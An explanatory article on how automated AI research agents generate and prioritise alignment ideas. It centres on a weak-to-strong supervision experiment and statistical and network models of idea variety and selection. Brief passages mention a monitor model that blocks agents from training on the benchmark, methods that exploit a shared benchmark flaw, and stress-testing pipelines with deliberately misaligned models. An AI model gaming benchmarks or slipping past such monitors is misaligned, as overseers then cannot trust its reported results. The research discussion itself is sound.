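# Generating and prioritising alignment research ideas with automated AI research agents

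## What idea generation and prioritisation mean in automated alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell whether they do. Much of the everyday work deals with specific failures. For example, a chatbot may give up a correct answer because the user disagrees (sycophancy), or help with a dangerous request because it is framed as role-play (a jailbreak). To fix such a failure, a researcher has to think of a remedy, usually a change to how the model is trained, then test it and check that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. There are too few researchers to test every candidate remedy this way.

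An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses such experiments with little human direction. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and workflow that let the model search the literature, write code and start training runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research. This excludes a chatbot that a person steers prompt by prompt. Idea generation is the part of an AAR's work that produces candidate methods. Prioritisation means deciding which candidate gets a training run, which result deserves a follow-up, when to give up on an approach, and which findings a human should look at.

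Machines that run their own experiments are older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace them to automated machine learning, which searches for good model designs and settings, and to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which some twenty years ago automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics. Jan Leike proposed automating alignment research in 2022, and in July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team to do it in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. The team would use 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. To align that first researcher, they proposed to develop a training method that scales, validate the resulting model,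 and stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether their techniques detected them. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected people to hand over the work task by task until AI did 99% or 99.9% of it. The share needs to be that high because if people must still do one task in a hundred, their time limits the gain to about a hundredfold. If the task they keep is choosing between ideas, the time they take to choose sets that limit. Working teams of automated alignment researchers followed in 2026. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Leike co-wrote, reported on nine parallel agents training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen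 and Kirchner, 2026) reported on teams of five agents working on ten separate failures.

### One research cycle

In the setup that Chen and colleagues built, four "librarian" agents read the literature on one failure, such as sycophancy, and write a shared survey before the search starts. Five AARs then work in parallel. Each one reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods. Suppose the top candidate is to train the model on pairs of near-identical questions, one with pressure from the user and one without, so that it learns to answer both alike. Before it has any results, the AAR writes this up as a short paper with the motivation, related work, data and training settings. A monitor, another copy of the model, reads the code and blocks anything that breaks the rules, such as training on the benchmark itself. Training takes about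 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the AAR posts the score and its code to a shared forum for the other four to read. The AAR then starts a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has already tried, and chooses again. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop rising.

When a full experiment takes more than half an hour, it usually makes sense to run a quick test of the chosen idea first. Wen and colleagues found that agents with no prescribed workflow did this on their own, designing a small, fast experiment to check the hypothesis behind an idea and moving to full training once it held. A fixed pipeline of proposing, planning, coding and running led agents to skip that check. This observation comes from development logs, not from a controlled comparison at full scale.

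An agent's seed is whatever it starts from, such as a research direction, a research idea or a set of papers. A research direction is a broad and often vague area. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the April experiment, gives two examples that were suggested in different agents' prompts: using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) and reweighting the training data. A research idea is specific enough to test, such as training a small classifier on the strong model's internal activations to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust. A method family is a group of similar ideas, and this classifier belongs to the family of methods that use model internals.

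In each cycle, the agent can explore by trying an untested direction, or exploit by improving the best method found so far. The shared forum makes exploitation easy because agents can copy and extend the leading method's code. Repeatedly changing a method to raise its score is called hill-climbing. The standard worry is that an agent that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a method that no small change improves, even though a different method would score much higher.

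### Four ways to lose an idea

Agents may never propose some ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI agents sets of five papers from twelve scientific fields and collected 219,655 proposals. Of these, 90.4% contained a new method, but only 10.5% contained a research question that was absent from the five papers. The exact shares deserve little weight, because a language model did the labelling and starting from five papers may partly explain why the agents kept to those papers' questions. The large gap between the shares is harder to dismiss. In alignment, the missing question may well concern a failure for which nobody has built a test, and Chen and colleagues point out that AARs then have nothing to hill-climb against.

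An agent may also propose a good idea and then reject it. Each AAR in the August experiments ranked its candidate ideas and wrote up only the top one. Mistakes in this ranking are very hard to detect because the rejected ideas are never scored. Choosing a bad idea is easier to detect because the idea is tried and its failure can be seen. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute.

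A promising idea may also be dropped because of a weak early result. Wen and colleagues describe a method that scores badly because its gradients explode, meaning that training has become numerically unstable. A search procedure that looks only at scores may drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, change the settings and rerun, and may recover a strong result. Changing the settings won't fix every false negative, though. In their experiments, directions that relied on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed. They blame the limited abilities of the small models they used and think the same directions might work on more capable ones, which rerunning on the small models would not reveal.

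Finally, a good idea can be lost even after it has succeeded. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them, so each method had to come with a short paper. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that such volume pressures reviewers to hurry, which leads them to miss errors. Hurried reviewers can miss good results just as easily. Agents also lose track of one another's findings. Wen and colleagues first stored results in a database that agents could query by keyword, but found that this limited what the agents retrieved. Copying every finding into each agent's own workspace worked best, because an agent could then come across results it would not have known to search for.

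Research taste is the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing before the results are in. It is disputed whether AARs need much of it. Anthropic suggests that volume might make up for a lack of taste if experiments are cheap enough. Wen and colleagues go further, writing that if taste just means picking directions that end up working, it is debatable whether one needs taste "or just diversity". In an earlier essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike similarly suggested letting the models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones repeatedly. Testing more ideas includes some that a poor ranking would have passed over, but it also produces more results to filter, so it helps only as far as the filter can be trusted.

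### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How far one can trust the filter depends on the task. In "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 essay on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike describes a spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, and Bowkis and colleagues build on this distinction. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

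People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise, and they include steering a body of research among them. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because its teams often cannot measure their goal directly, whereas a team trying to make a model more capable usually can. An alignment team wants to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful, but cannot safely deploy it to find out. It measures stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then has to judge how well these predict the model's behaviour once deployed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research along similar lines, from "number-go-up"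 work, which is judged by whether a metric improved, through normal science to conceptual work.

AAR experiments have so far deliberately stayed near the crisp end, because a score lets agents run the cycle hundreds of times without asking anyone. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that several areas of alignment now have usable measures, including automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third, an LLM judge, grades the transcript. Crisp tasks still involve fuzzy choices. Bowkis and colleagues give examples from automated red teaming (the search for ways to make a model misbehave), including which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did.

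### Measuring the variety of ideas

If agents may fail to propose an idea at all, it helps to know how widely they are looking. One common measure sorts ideas into method families and computes the Shannon entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas or agents in a given family, and the sum runs over all families in use. The unit is bits. Take nine agents, five of them in one family, two in another and one each in two more:

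| Family | Agents | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.556 | 0.471 |
| B | 2 | 0.222 | 0.482 |
| C | 1 | 0.111 | 0.352 |
| D | 1 | 0.111 | 0.352 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 1.66 |

For nine agents, entropy ranges from zero, when all are in one family, to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, when each is in a different family. Wen and colleagues use the term "entropy collapse" for the fall towards zero as parallel agents converge on a few families.

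The entropy depends heavily on how someone draws the families. Splitting family A above into two variants, with three and two agents, raises it from 1.66 to about 2.20 bits, although no agent has changed what it is doing. Counting methods by name can also inflate the entropy. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research problems, agents produced four methods for continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones), and all four combined the same kind of small trainable add-on with the same kind of penalty on changing important weights. Counting these methods by name gives four families and 2 bits, whereas counting them by mechanism gives one family and zero bits.

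Entropy also depends on the period over which it is computed. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort ideas into eleven fixed families, one of them "other", and computed entropy across the agents active at each step. Chen and colleagues drew seven to ten families from the literature on each failure and computed entropy over a sliding window of 41 methods. They divided this by its maximum, log₂ of the number of families, to get an evenness score between 0 and 1 that can be compared across failures. A team whose agents all moved together from one family to the next would score zero at almost every step on Wen and colleagues' measure but could still look varied on Chen and colleagues', so the two sets of figures should not be compared directly.

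The other common measure is the average distance between every pair of ideas, which doesn't require sorting them into families. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Three ideas with pairwise distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 have an average of 0.4, and nine ideas would need 36 comparisons. Tang and Yang call this average "exploration breadth". *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of AI-generated product ideas, uses the same quantity, expressed as 1 minus the average pairwise similarity.

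Average distance can hide clustering, because two tight clusters far apart may score as well as an even spread. The product study found that pushing a model towards eccentricity moved its ideas outward, but clusters remained. A larger limitation is that the average doesn't measure value, since a nonsensical proposal that resembles nothing else also raises it. Tang and Yang therefore estimate value separately, from the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to each idea. Of the five models they tested, GPT-5.4 produced the most tightly bunched ideas, and the human papers nearest to those ideas were the most cited. The estimate is rough. When Tang and Yang tried it on human papers, a paper's citations had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with those of the papers nearest to it.

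## What theory says about variety, communication and selection

A team of AARs working on one failure usually needs only one method that works, so its success depends much more on its best idea than on the average quality of its ideas. If nine agents all try versions of one method, the versions tend to succeed or fail together, and the team gains little by choosing the best. It gains more when the methods have little in common, because some will probably be much better than others. This gain can be calculated statistically.

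### The gain from picking the best of n ideas

Suppose a team has n ideas whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that any two of them have correlation c. The value of idea i is then

vᵢ = μ + s√c · g + s√(1 − c) · zᵢ

where g and all the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The g term is luck that all the ideas share. If every idea relies on a model's internals, for example, they all do badly when the internals hold no useful signal. The zᵢ term is specific to idea i.

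Shared luck averages zero and moves every idea by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which idea is best. The best idea is therefore the one with the largest zᵢ, whose average is m(n), the expected maximum of n independent standard normals. The expected gain over a randomly chosen idea is then s√(1 − c) · m(n). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to derive the means of ranked, equally correlated normals from the independent case.

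A real team sees scores and not true values. Let r be the correlation between score and true value within the pool. If an idea scores one standard deviation above the pool's average, its true value is on average only r standard deviations above. The top scorer is m(n) standard deviations above average in score, so

expected gain = r · s · √(1 − c) · m(n)

For nine ideas, m(9) is about 1.485, which gives these gains:

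| Correlation c | √(1 − c) | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.66 s | 0.33 s |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 1.05 s | 0.53 s |
| 0.2 | 0.894 | 1.33 s | 0.66 s |

With perfect scoring, nine weakly correlated ideas yield twice the gain of nine highly correlated ones. Closing that gap takes many more attempts because m(n) grows slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing m(n), gives 2.51 for 100 attempts and 2.75 for 200. At c = 0.8, matching the nine weakly correlated ideas requires an m(n) of 2.97, which takes about 400 attempts.

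### Noisy scores and the winner's curse

Halving r halves the gain. Selecting from nine varied ideas with r = 0.5 does no better than selecting from nine similar ideas with perfectly accurate scores, so poor scoring can cancel the whole benefit of variety.

In practice r also depends on how varied the ideas are. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of s, however similar the ideas are. At c = 0.8 the ideas have similar true values, so which one scores highest depends largely on noise. r is then only 0.41, and the gain is 0.27 s. At c = 0.2 the true values lie further apart, so r rises to 0.67 and the gain to 0.89 s, more than three times as large. With a fixed amount of noise, variety is therefore worth relatively more than the table suggests, although both gains are smaller than with perfect scores.

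Noise also makes the top-scoring idea look better than it is, because the top score is usually partly luck. *Optimizer's curse*, an encyclopaedia entry, quotes the standard illustration from James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006). Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

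In auctions this is called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made money. Likewise, the more ideas compete, the more luck tends to inflate the winning score.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of the error for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the best-scoring one. If the noise is independent of true value, a fraction r² of the winner's measured lead over the pool's average is real and the rest is luck. For nine ideas with c = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the winner appears to be 2.66 s above average but is actually 0.66 s above, so three quarters of its measured lead is luck.

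Hill-climbing can make this worse, because an agent that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some harmful changes. Suppose a change lowers true performance by e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so the log records a gain of about half of e instead of a loss of e.

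The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on fresh data, because the luck that raised its first score doesn't affect the new one. A team can also shrink each score towards the average before comparing candidates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of Bayesian correction. Shrinking lowers the winner's expected score. It also changes the ranking when some method families give much noisier results than others, though not when all scores are equally noisy. *Decision System Engineering* points out that a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many candidates from the noisier group, and that those it admits are worse.

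Errors that affect every score are harder to notice. If every method exploits the same flaw in a benchmark, the ranking may still be right while every score is too high. Rerunning the winner on that benchmark would repeat the error, which is one reason to use a held-out test.

### Where the calculation fails

The most important assumption is that variety leaves the average quality μ unchanged. An agent's first choice is usually its best guess, so telling it to try something else may lead to worse ideas. With perfect scoring, lowering c from 0.8 to 0.2 still gives a net gain if average quality falls by less than 0.38 s with three ideas, 0.66 s with nine or 1.12 s with a hundred. At r = 0.5 these limits are halved. The same drop in average quality may therefore outweigh the benefit of variety for a small team with noisy scores but not for a large team with reliable ones.

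The formula also assumes a normal distribution for convenience. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, the best of a varied set will be further ahead than the formula predicts. If the score has a ceiling that several ordinary methods already reach, variety adds little. When each idea either works or fails, the useful quantity is the chance that at least one works. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, nine independent ideas give a 61% chance of at least one success. If the nine agents are pursuing only two distinct ideas, that chance falls to 19%.

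Real ideas come in clusters, with high correlations within a method family and lower ones between families. In the extreme case, where nine ideas form three independent families of three identical ideas, the gain is m(3), or 0.85 s, instead of the 1.49 s expected from nine independent ideas. Neither entropy nor embedding distance measures c, which is the correlation between the ideas' values. Two proposals can use different words, and even different mechanisms, and still fail for the same reason.

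Shared luck averages out over many pools of ideas, but at c = 0.8 it adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.89 s to the result of any single pool. This is larger than the varied team's average gain of 0.66 s, so comparing one run of a varied team with one run of a uniform team gives weak evidence about whether variety helps.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the team draws one batch of ideas and then scores them. But AARs choose again after every result, and they read one another's results first. Philosophers of science have studied such situations with models of scientific communities.

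### Dividing a team between methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule as quickly as possible. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures by building models. They all agree that crystallography gives a single chemist the better chance, so they all choose it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

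Kitcher's point is that the best choice for each person, taken alone, can be a bad allocation for the group. In the simplest version of the model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the highest chance the method can reach, and k measures how quickly extra workers bring it there. If there are N workers in total and at most one of the two methods can succeed, the best number to put on method 1 is

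n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and the group should split whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Take nine workers with k = 0.3, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.25. If all nine use the better method, they succeed 47% of the time. Six on the better method and three on the worse one succeed 57% of the time, because the seventh, eighth and ninth workers add very little to a method that already has six.

This depends on the first few workers adding the most. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of workers, where the chance of success rises slowly at first and then quickly. If such methods need the whole workforce or more to reach their potential, everyone should work on the more promising one. An alignment method that takes many rounds of debugging may be like this, and a team that puts one agent on each of nine such methods could fail at all nine.

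Human scientists have some incentive to spread out. Kitcher shows that when they compete for a prize, a less popular method can attract people because fewer rivals would share the credit. In the example above, prize-seekers would settle at a split of eight and one, which succeeds 52% of the time, better than full agreement but worse than the best split. AARs don't need this incentive because whoever runs them can assign the directions. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all research in this way. The monarch judges the merits of theories without error, whereas the operator of a team of AARs has to guess p₁ and p₂.

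The assumption that everyone ranks the methods identically is an idealisation for human chemists, but it may be nearly true for copies of one AI model. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent days improving a language model through further training. Within the first hour, all four had picked the same public dataset as their largest source of fine-tuning data, without running a controlled comparison with another. Of the 447 datasets available, they looked at 43 and used 27. They could already read one another's files, so their choices weren't fully independent, but they began actively sharing notes and models only at about hour 16. Later attempts to diversify the team failed.

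### Communication and premature agreement

Communication can lead researchers who start with different opinions to agree. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. It is in fact better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it, each with a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse. Once all four have seen both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now thinks the new treatment is better, so they stop testing it and get no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

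If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test. In this example, there is a 16% chance that both tests mislead in this way.

Zollman's general model is a two-armed bandit, in which each agent repeatedly chooses between a familiar option with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each agent picks the option it currently thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs on its own results and those of the agents it is connected to. Zollman compared three networks: a cycle, where each agent sees two neighbours' results; a wheel, which is a cycle plus one agent connected to all the others; and a complete network, where every agent sees all the results. Across 10,000 simulated runs for each group size, the cycle settled on the better option most often and the complete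 network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

An unlucky run of results reaches everyone in a complete network but only nearby agents in a sparse one, so somebody usually keeps testing the better option. In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same effect. Agents with strong initial beliefs keep working on their preferred option through a run of bad results, even when they see everyone's results. Groups with both sparse communication and strong initial beliefs did badly because they failed to agree. In these models, groups benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for agents to test the options properly and then ends.

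It is less clear how often this matters. Zollman's simulations used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are very hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model over a much wider range of settings. With ten agents making 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle found it in every run but took 1,977.

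Limiting communication therefore helps only when the evidence is weak, which happens when the options are close in value, the group is small or each round produces little data. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) found a similar pattern in other simulations, where groups settled on the wrong answer only in complete networks and on harder problems. Its more realistic network, whose links changed over time, reached the right answer less often than most of the standard networks. Some of its agents were cut off from the rest and never saw the evidence that would have changed their beliefs.

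Rosenstock and colleagues also question the remedy, since hiding data is an odd response to a shortage of good data. They suggest using agents that keep exploring both options, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Either change prevents early agreement while letting everyone see all the evidence.

### Agents that share a forum

A shared forum that every agent reads is a complete network. Alignment experiments also meet at least two of the conditions under which Zollman's effect appears. Chen and colleagues' teams were small, with five agents each, and a single training run is a very small sample. The options are close in value in some cases but not in others. When they are almost equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. It is more worrying when a much better method looks no better than its rival because its only run went badly.

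The bandit model also leaves out the main benefit of a forum. Its agents choose between two fixed options, so they can learn from each other which is better but can't combine or improve them. AARs can copy working code and build on it. In the earlier formula, a forum raises both the average quality μ and the correlation c, because agents start from the same, better methods. For nine agents with perfect scoring, a forum that raised c from 0.2 to 0.8 would have to raise average quality by more than 0.66 s to be worth having.

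There is evidence that communication between agents can improve their results substantially. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that share a log and a results board with the best of the same number of independent agents. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. It took 33 independent agents to match the team. The average team member also scored as well on efficiency of play as the best of five independent agents (8.9% against 8.8%), so sharing had improved the whole group, which selection alone cannot do.

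Early convergence didn't hurt in another of their tasks, which was to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four agents began with different approaches. When one found a promising design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes and improved different parts of it. Their smallest program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four agents working independently.

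These teams worked under favourable conditions. The tasks gave clear feedback on whether a change had helped, so r was high. On a benchmark of computer tasks with less reliable intermediate feedback, a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Teams also did worse than a single agent when their members had to share one agent's budget. To protect variety, the instructions required each agent to claim a distinct approach at the start, switch only after seeing a clearly better result, and keep one meaningful variation of its own even after switching. The experiments therefore support communication combined with rules against early agreement, but they don't show how well communication works without such rules. Chen and colleagues' runs with and without a forum test communication on alignment problems directly.

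What agents post may matter as much as whether they post. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates two groups weighing rival theories of combustion. One group measured the gas that burning takes up, and the other measured the change in the solid's mass. When agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favouring the wrong theory, while the mass group favoured the right one. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on the right one. A leaderboard resembles sharing preferences because it shows agents which method is winning, while logs and code let them learn from a method without being told to prefer it. Removing the leaderboard should therefore preserve disagreement for longer, but in this simulation sharing preferences corrected the group that was wrong.

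A team can also keep the leaderboard and change how agents use it. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. For AARs, this would mean that each agent builds on any method that scores above its own, so that several lines of work keep improving at once. An agent that always starts from the top entry is also the most exposed to the winner's curse, because the top entry is the one whose rank is most likely to be due to luck.

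## The weak-to-strong supervision experiment with assigned directions

A shared forum helps agents build on each other's work, but it also exposes them all to the same early results, which can make their ideas converge. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this with little extra effort by giving each agent a different starting direction before the search began. This team did much better than a second team that had the same forum and tools but no assigned directions. This is the clearest result in favour of variety from an actual alignment problem.

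### Training on a weak model's labels

The problem stands in for one that people expect to face later. Developers train today's models partly on human judgements of their answers, and those judgements become less reliable as the models come to know more than the judges. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) proposed studying this with two language models, a small one acting as the human supervisor and a large one as its student.

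They first train the small model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. They then train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance is the "strong ceiling". The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

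Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. Dividing by the gap magnifies measurement error when the gap is narrow. In this example, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy shifts PGR by 0.05. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same procedure and formula.

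A student trained only on weak labels recovers much more of the gap on some tasks than on others. With models from the GPT-4 family, Burns and colleagues often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks when the student was large. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Wen and colleagues ran their search on this harder kind of task.

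The setup may still be easier than the real problem. Burns and colleagues point out that the strong model has already read a great deal of human-level work, so the knowledge it needs may be easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge. Future models may also be very good at imitating human judges, including their errors, while today's large models may not be good at imitating a small model's errors.

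### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues chose two open models from the Qwen family, one with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The gap between them was wide, the teacher did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours. The researchers built three datasets of two-way choices: which of two chat answers is better, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. The agents searched for methods only on the chat data, and the researchers kept the maths and code data to test whether those methods carried over.

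To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods. The first trains the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on those the teacher is confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, uses the student's own judgements without labels. The fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The researchers' best PGR on the chat data was 0.23.

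The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in teams of nine. Each had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment, with helper code for training models and working versions of the human baselines. Agents could post findings to the forum and exchange code with each other. The sandbox held no correct labels, so agents sent their students' predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. They could do this any number of times. The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

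The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours tuning existing methods, a seventh of the agents' total time. The agents could invent new methods and had the humans' code to start from. The two scores show how much $18,000 of automated search can add to a week of human tuning on a similar problem, but they provide little evidence of how an agent compares with a person who has the same time and freedom. The comparison between the two teams of agents is more useful for the question of variety.

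### Teams with and without directions

The researchers described the successful team's directions as "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). One direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. An agent given this direction had to work out a method and decide each next step itself.

The directed team improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic puts the undirected team's final score at almost three times the human baseline, which makes it just under 0.69. Capable agents with a lot of computing time and a shared forum therefore achieved roughly three fifths of the directed team's improvement over the human baseline without any directions. Directions mattered most at higher scores, as the undirected team left about 31% of the gap open while the directed team left 3%.

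Wen and colleagues also compared the variety of the teams' ideas by tracking their entropy across eleven families at each step. The families were self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself. The directed team's ideas stayed spread across the families.

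Some of that spread was designed, since the prompts gave the agents different starting directions. Its persistence is more informative, because every agent could see which methods were scoring best and could have switched. Stubborn agents in Zollman's network models preserve disagreement in much the same way.

Late in the entropy curves, a team's entropy can fall even if no agent changes its approach, because agents stopped at different times. The maximum possible entropy falls with the number still working, from 3.17 bits for nine agents to 2.32 for five. Wen and colleagues dropped the points with fewer than five active agents and marked the number of agents and families behind each remaining point, so readers can check for this effect.

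Variety may not have caused the higher score, because a direction also carries information. If people who knew the field wrote directions that suggested good methods, the directed team had an advantage unrelated to variety. A single excellent direction could even have produced the higher score while the other eight contributed nothing useful. Relatedly, Clark notes that the humans supplied some of the diversity, and he regards proposing directions as the only meaningful role they had left.

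Two more teams would help to separate these explanations, one with all nine agents starting from the single best direction and one with each agent starting from a different direction written by a model. Wen and colleagues report neither. They do say that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, which makes it less likely that the directions simply passed on good guesses about the answer. A list limited to the directions the researchers believed in would also have left out some that worked.

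Chance is harder to rule out, because there was only one team in each condition. The researchers put 90% confidence intervals around their entropy curves by resampling the agents within a team and recomputing the entropy each time. But the nine agents read one another's results, so they aren't independent trials, and resampling them can't show how differently another team with the same instructions would have behaved.

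The same goes for the final scores. If the scores of identically configured teams had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two such teams would have a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed gap of about 0.28 would be twice that, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If the standard deviation between teams were 0.2, a gap of that size would be unremarkable. Wen and colleagues report no repeat runs to estimate the true figure from. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition in their later experiments, the repeats differed from each other by more than the conditions being compared did. They used a different measure on a different problem, so their figures don't apply directly here, but this variation is a good reason not to rely on one run per condition.

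The result also comes from a single, convenient problem. It has one score, each experiment is quick, and people had already chosen the target. Bowkis and colleagues place the experiment at an early stage of automation for this reason. On the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the breadth of the agents' ideas did not track their scores.

People can also use a directed team to compare the directions themselves. Wen and colleagues think people could have such agents find out, among other things, how well a direction would turn out after a given number of GPU-hours. Their experiment did this crudely, with one agent on each direction. A poor result may then come from a poor direction or an unlucky agent, and if an agent borrows code from its neighbours, its result no longer reflects its own direction alone. Several agents per direction, sharing results only within their group,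 would give a better estimate but cost more.

### Choices made during development

Before the main experiment, Wen and colleagues tried several other agent configurations. They describe the results as consistent across many development runs, but they did not validate them at full scale and report no scores. They conclude that agents generally do better with less imposed structure. Assigning directions also imposes structure, so the lesson is narrower than that. It helped to fix where an agent started and leave the rest open.

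They learned this partly because agents did much worse when they worked from the pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards a few families of ideas, again including self-training, which narrowed the search before any agent began. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate among models reduced this skew but didn't remove it. Agents also wasted compute on weak ideas they had committed to. A vague direction avoids that waste because the agent chooses a specific idea during the search and can replace it with another in the same direction.

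However, the pool was also less varied than the list of directions, and Claude had written it, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the level of detail. A varied pool of specific ideas from human experts might have done better. Chen and colleagues later tried human-written ideas as seeds.

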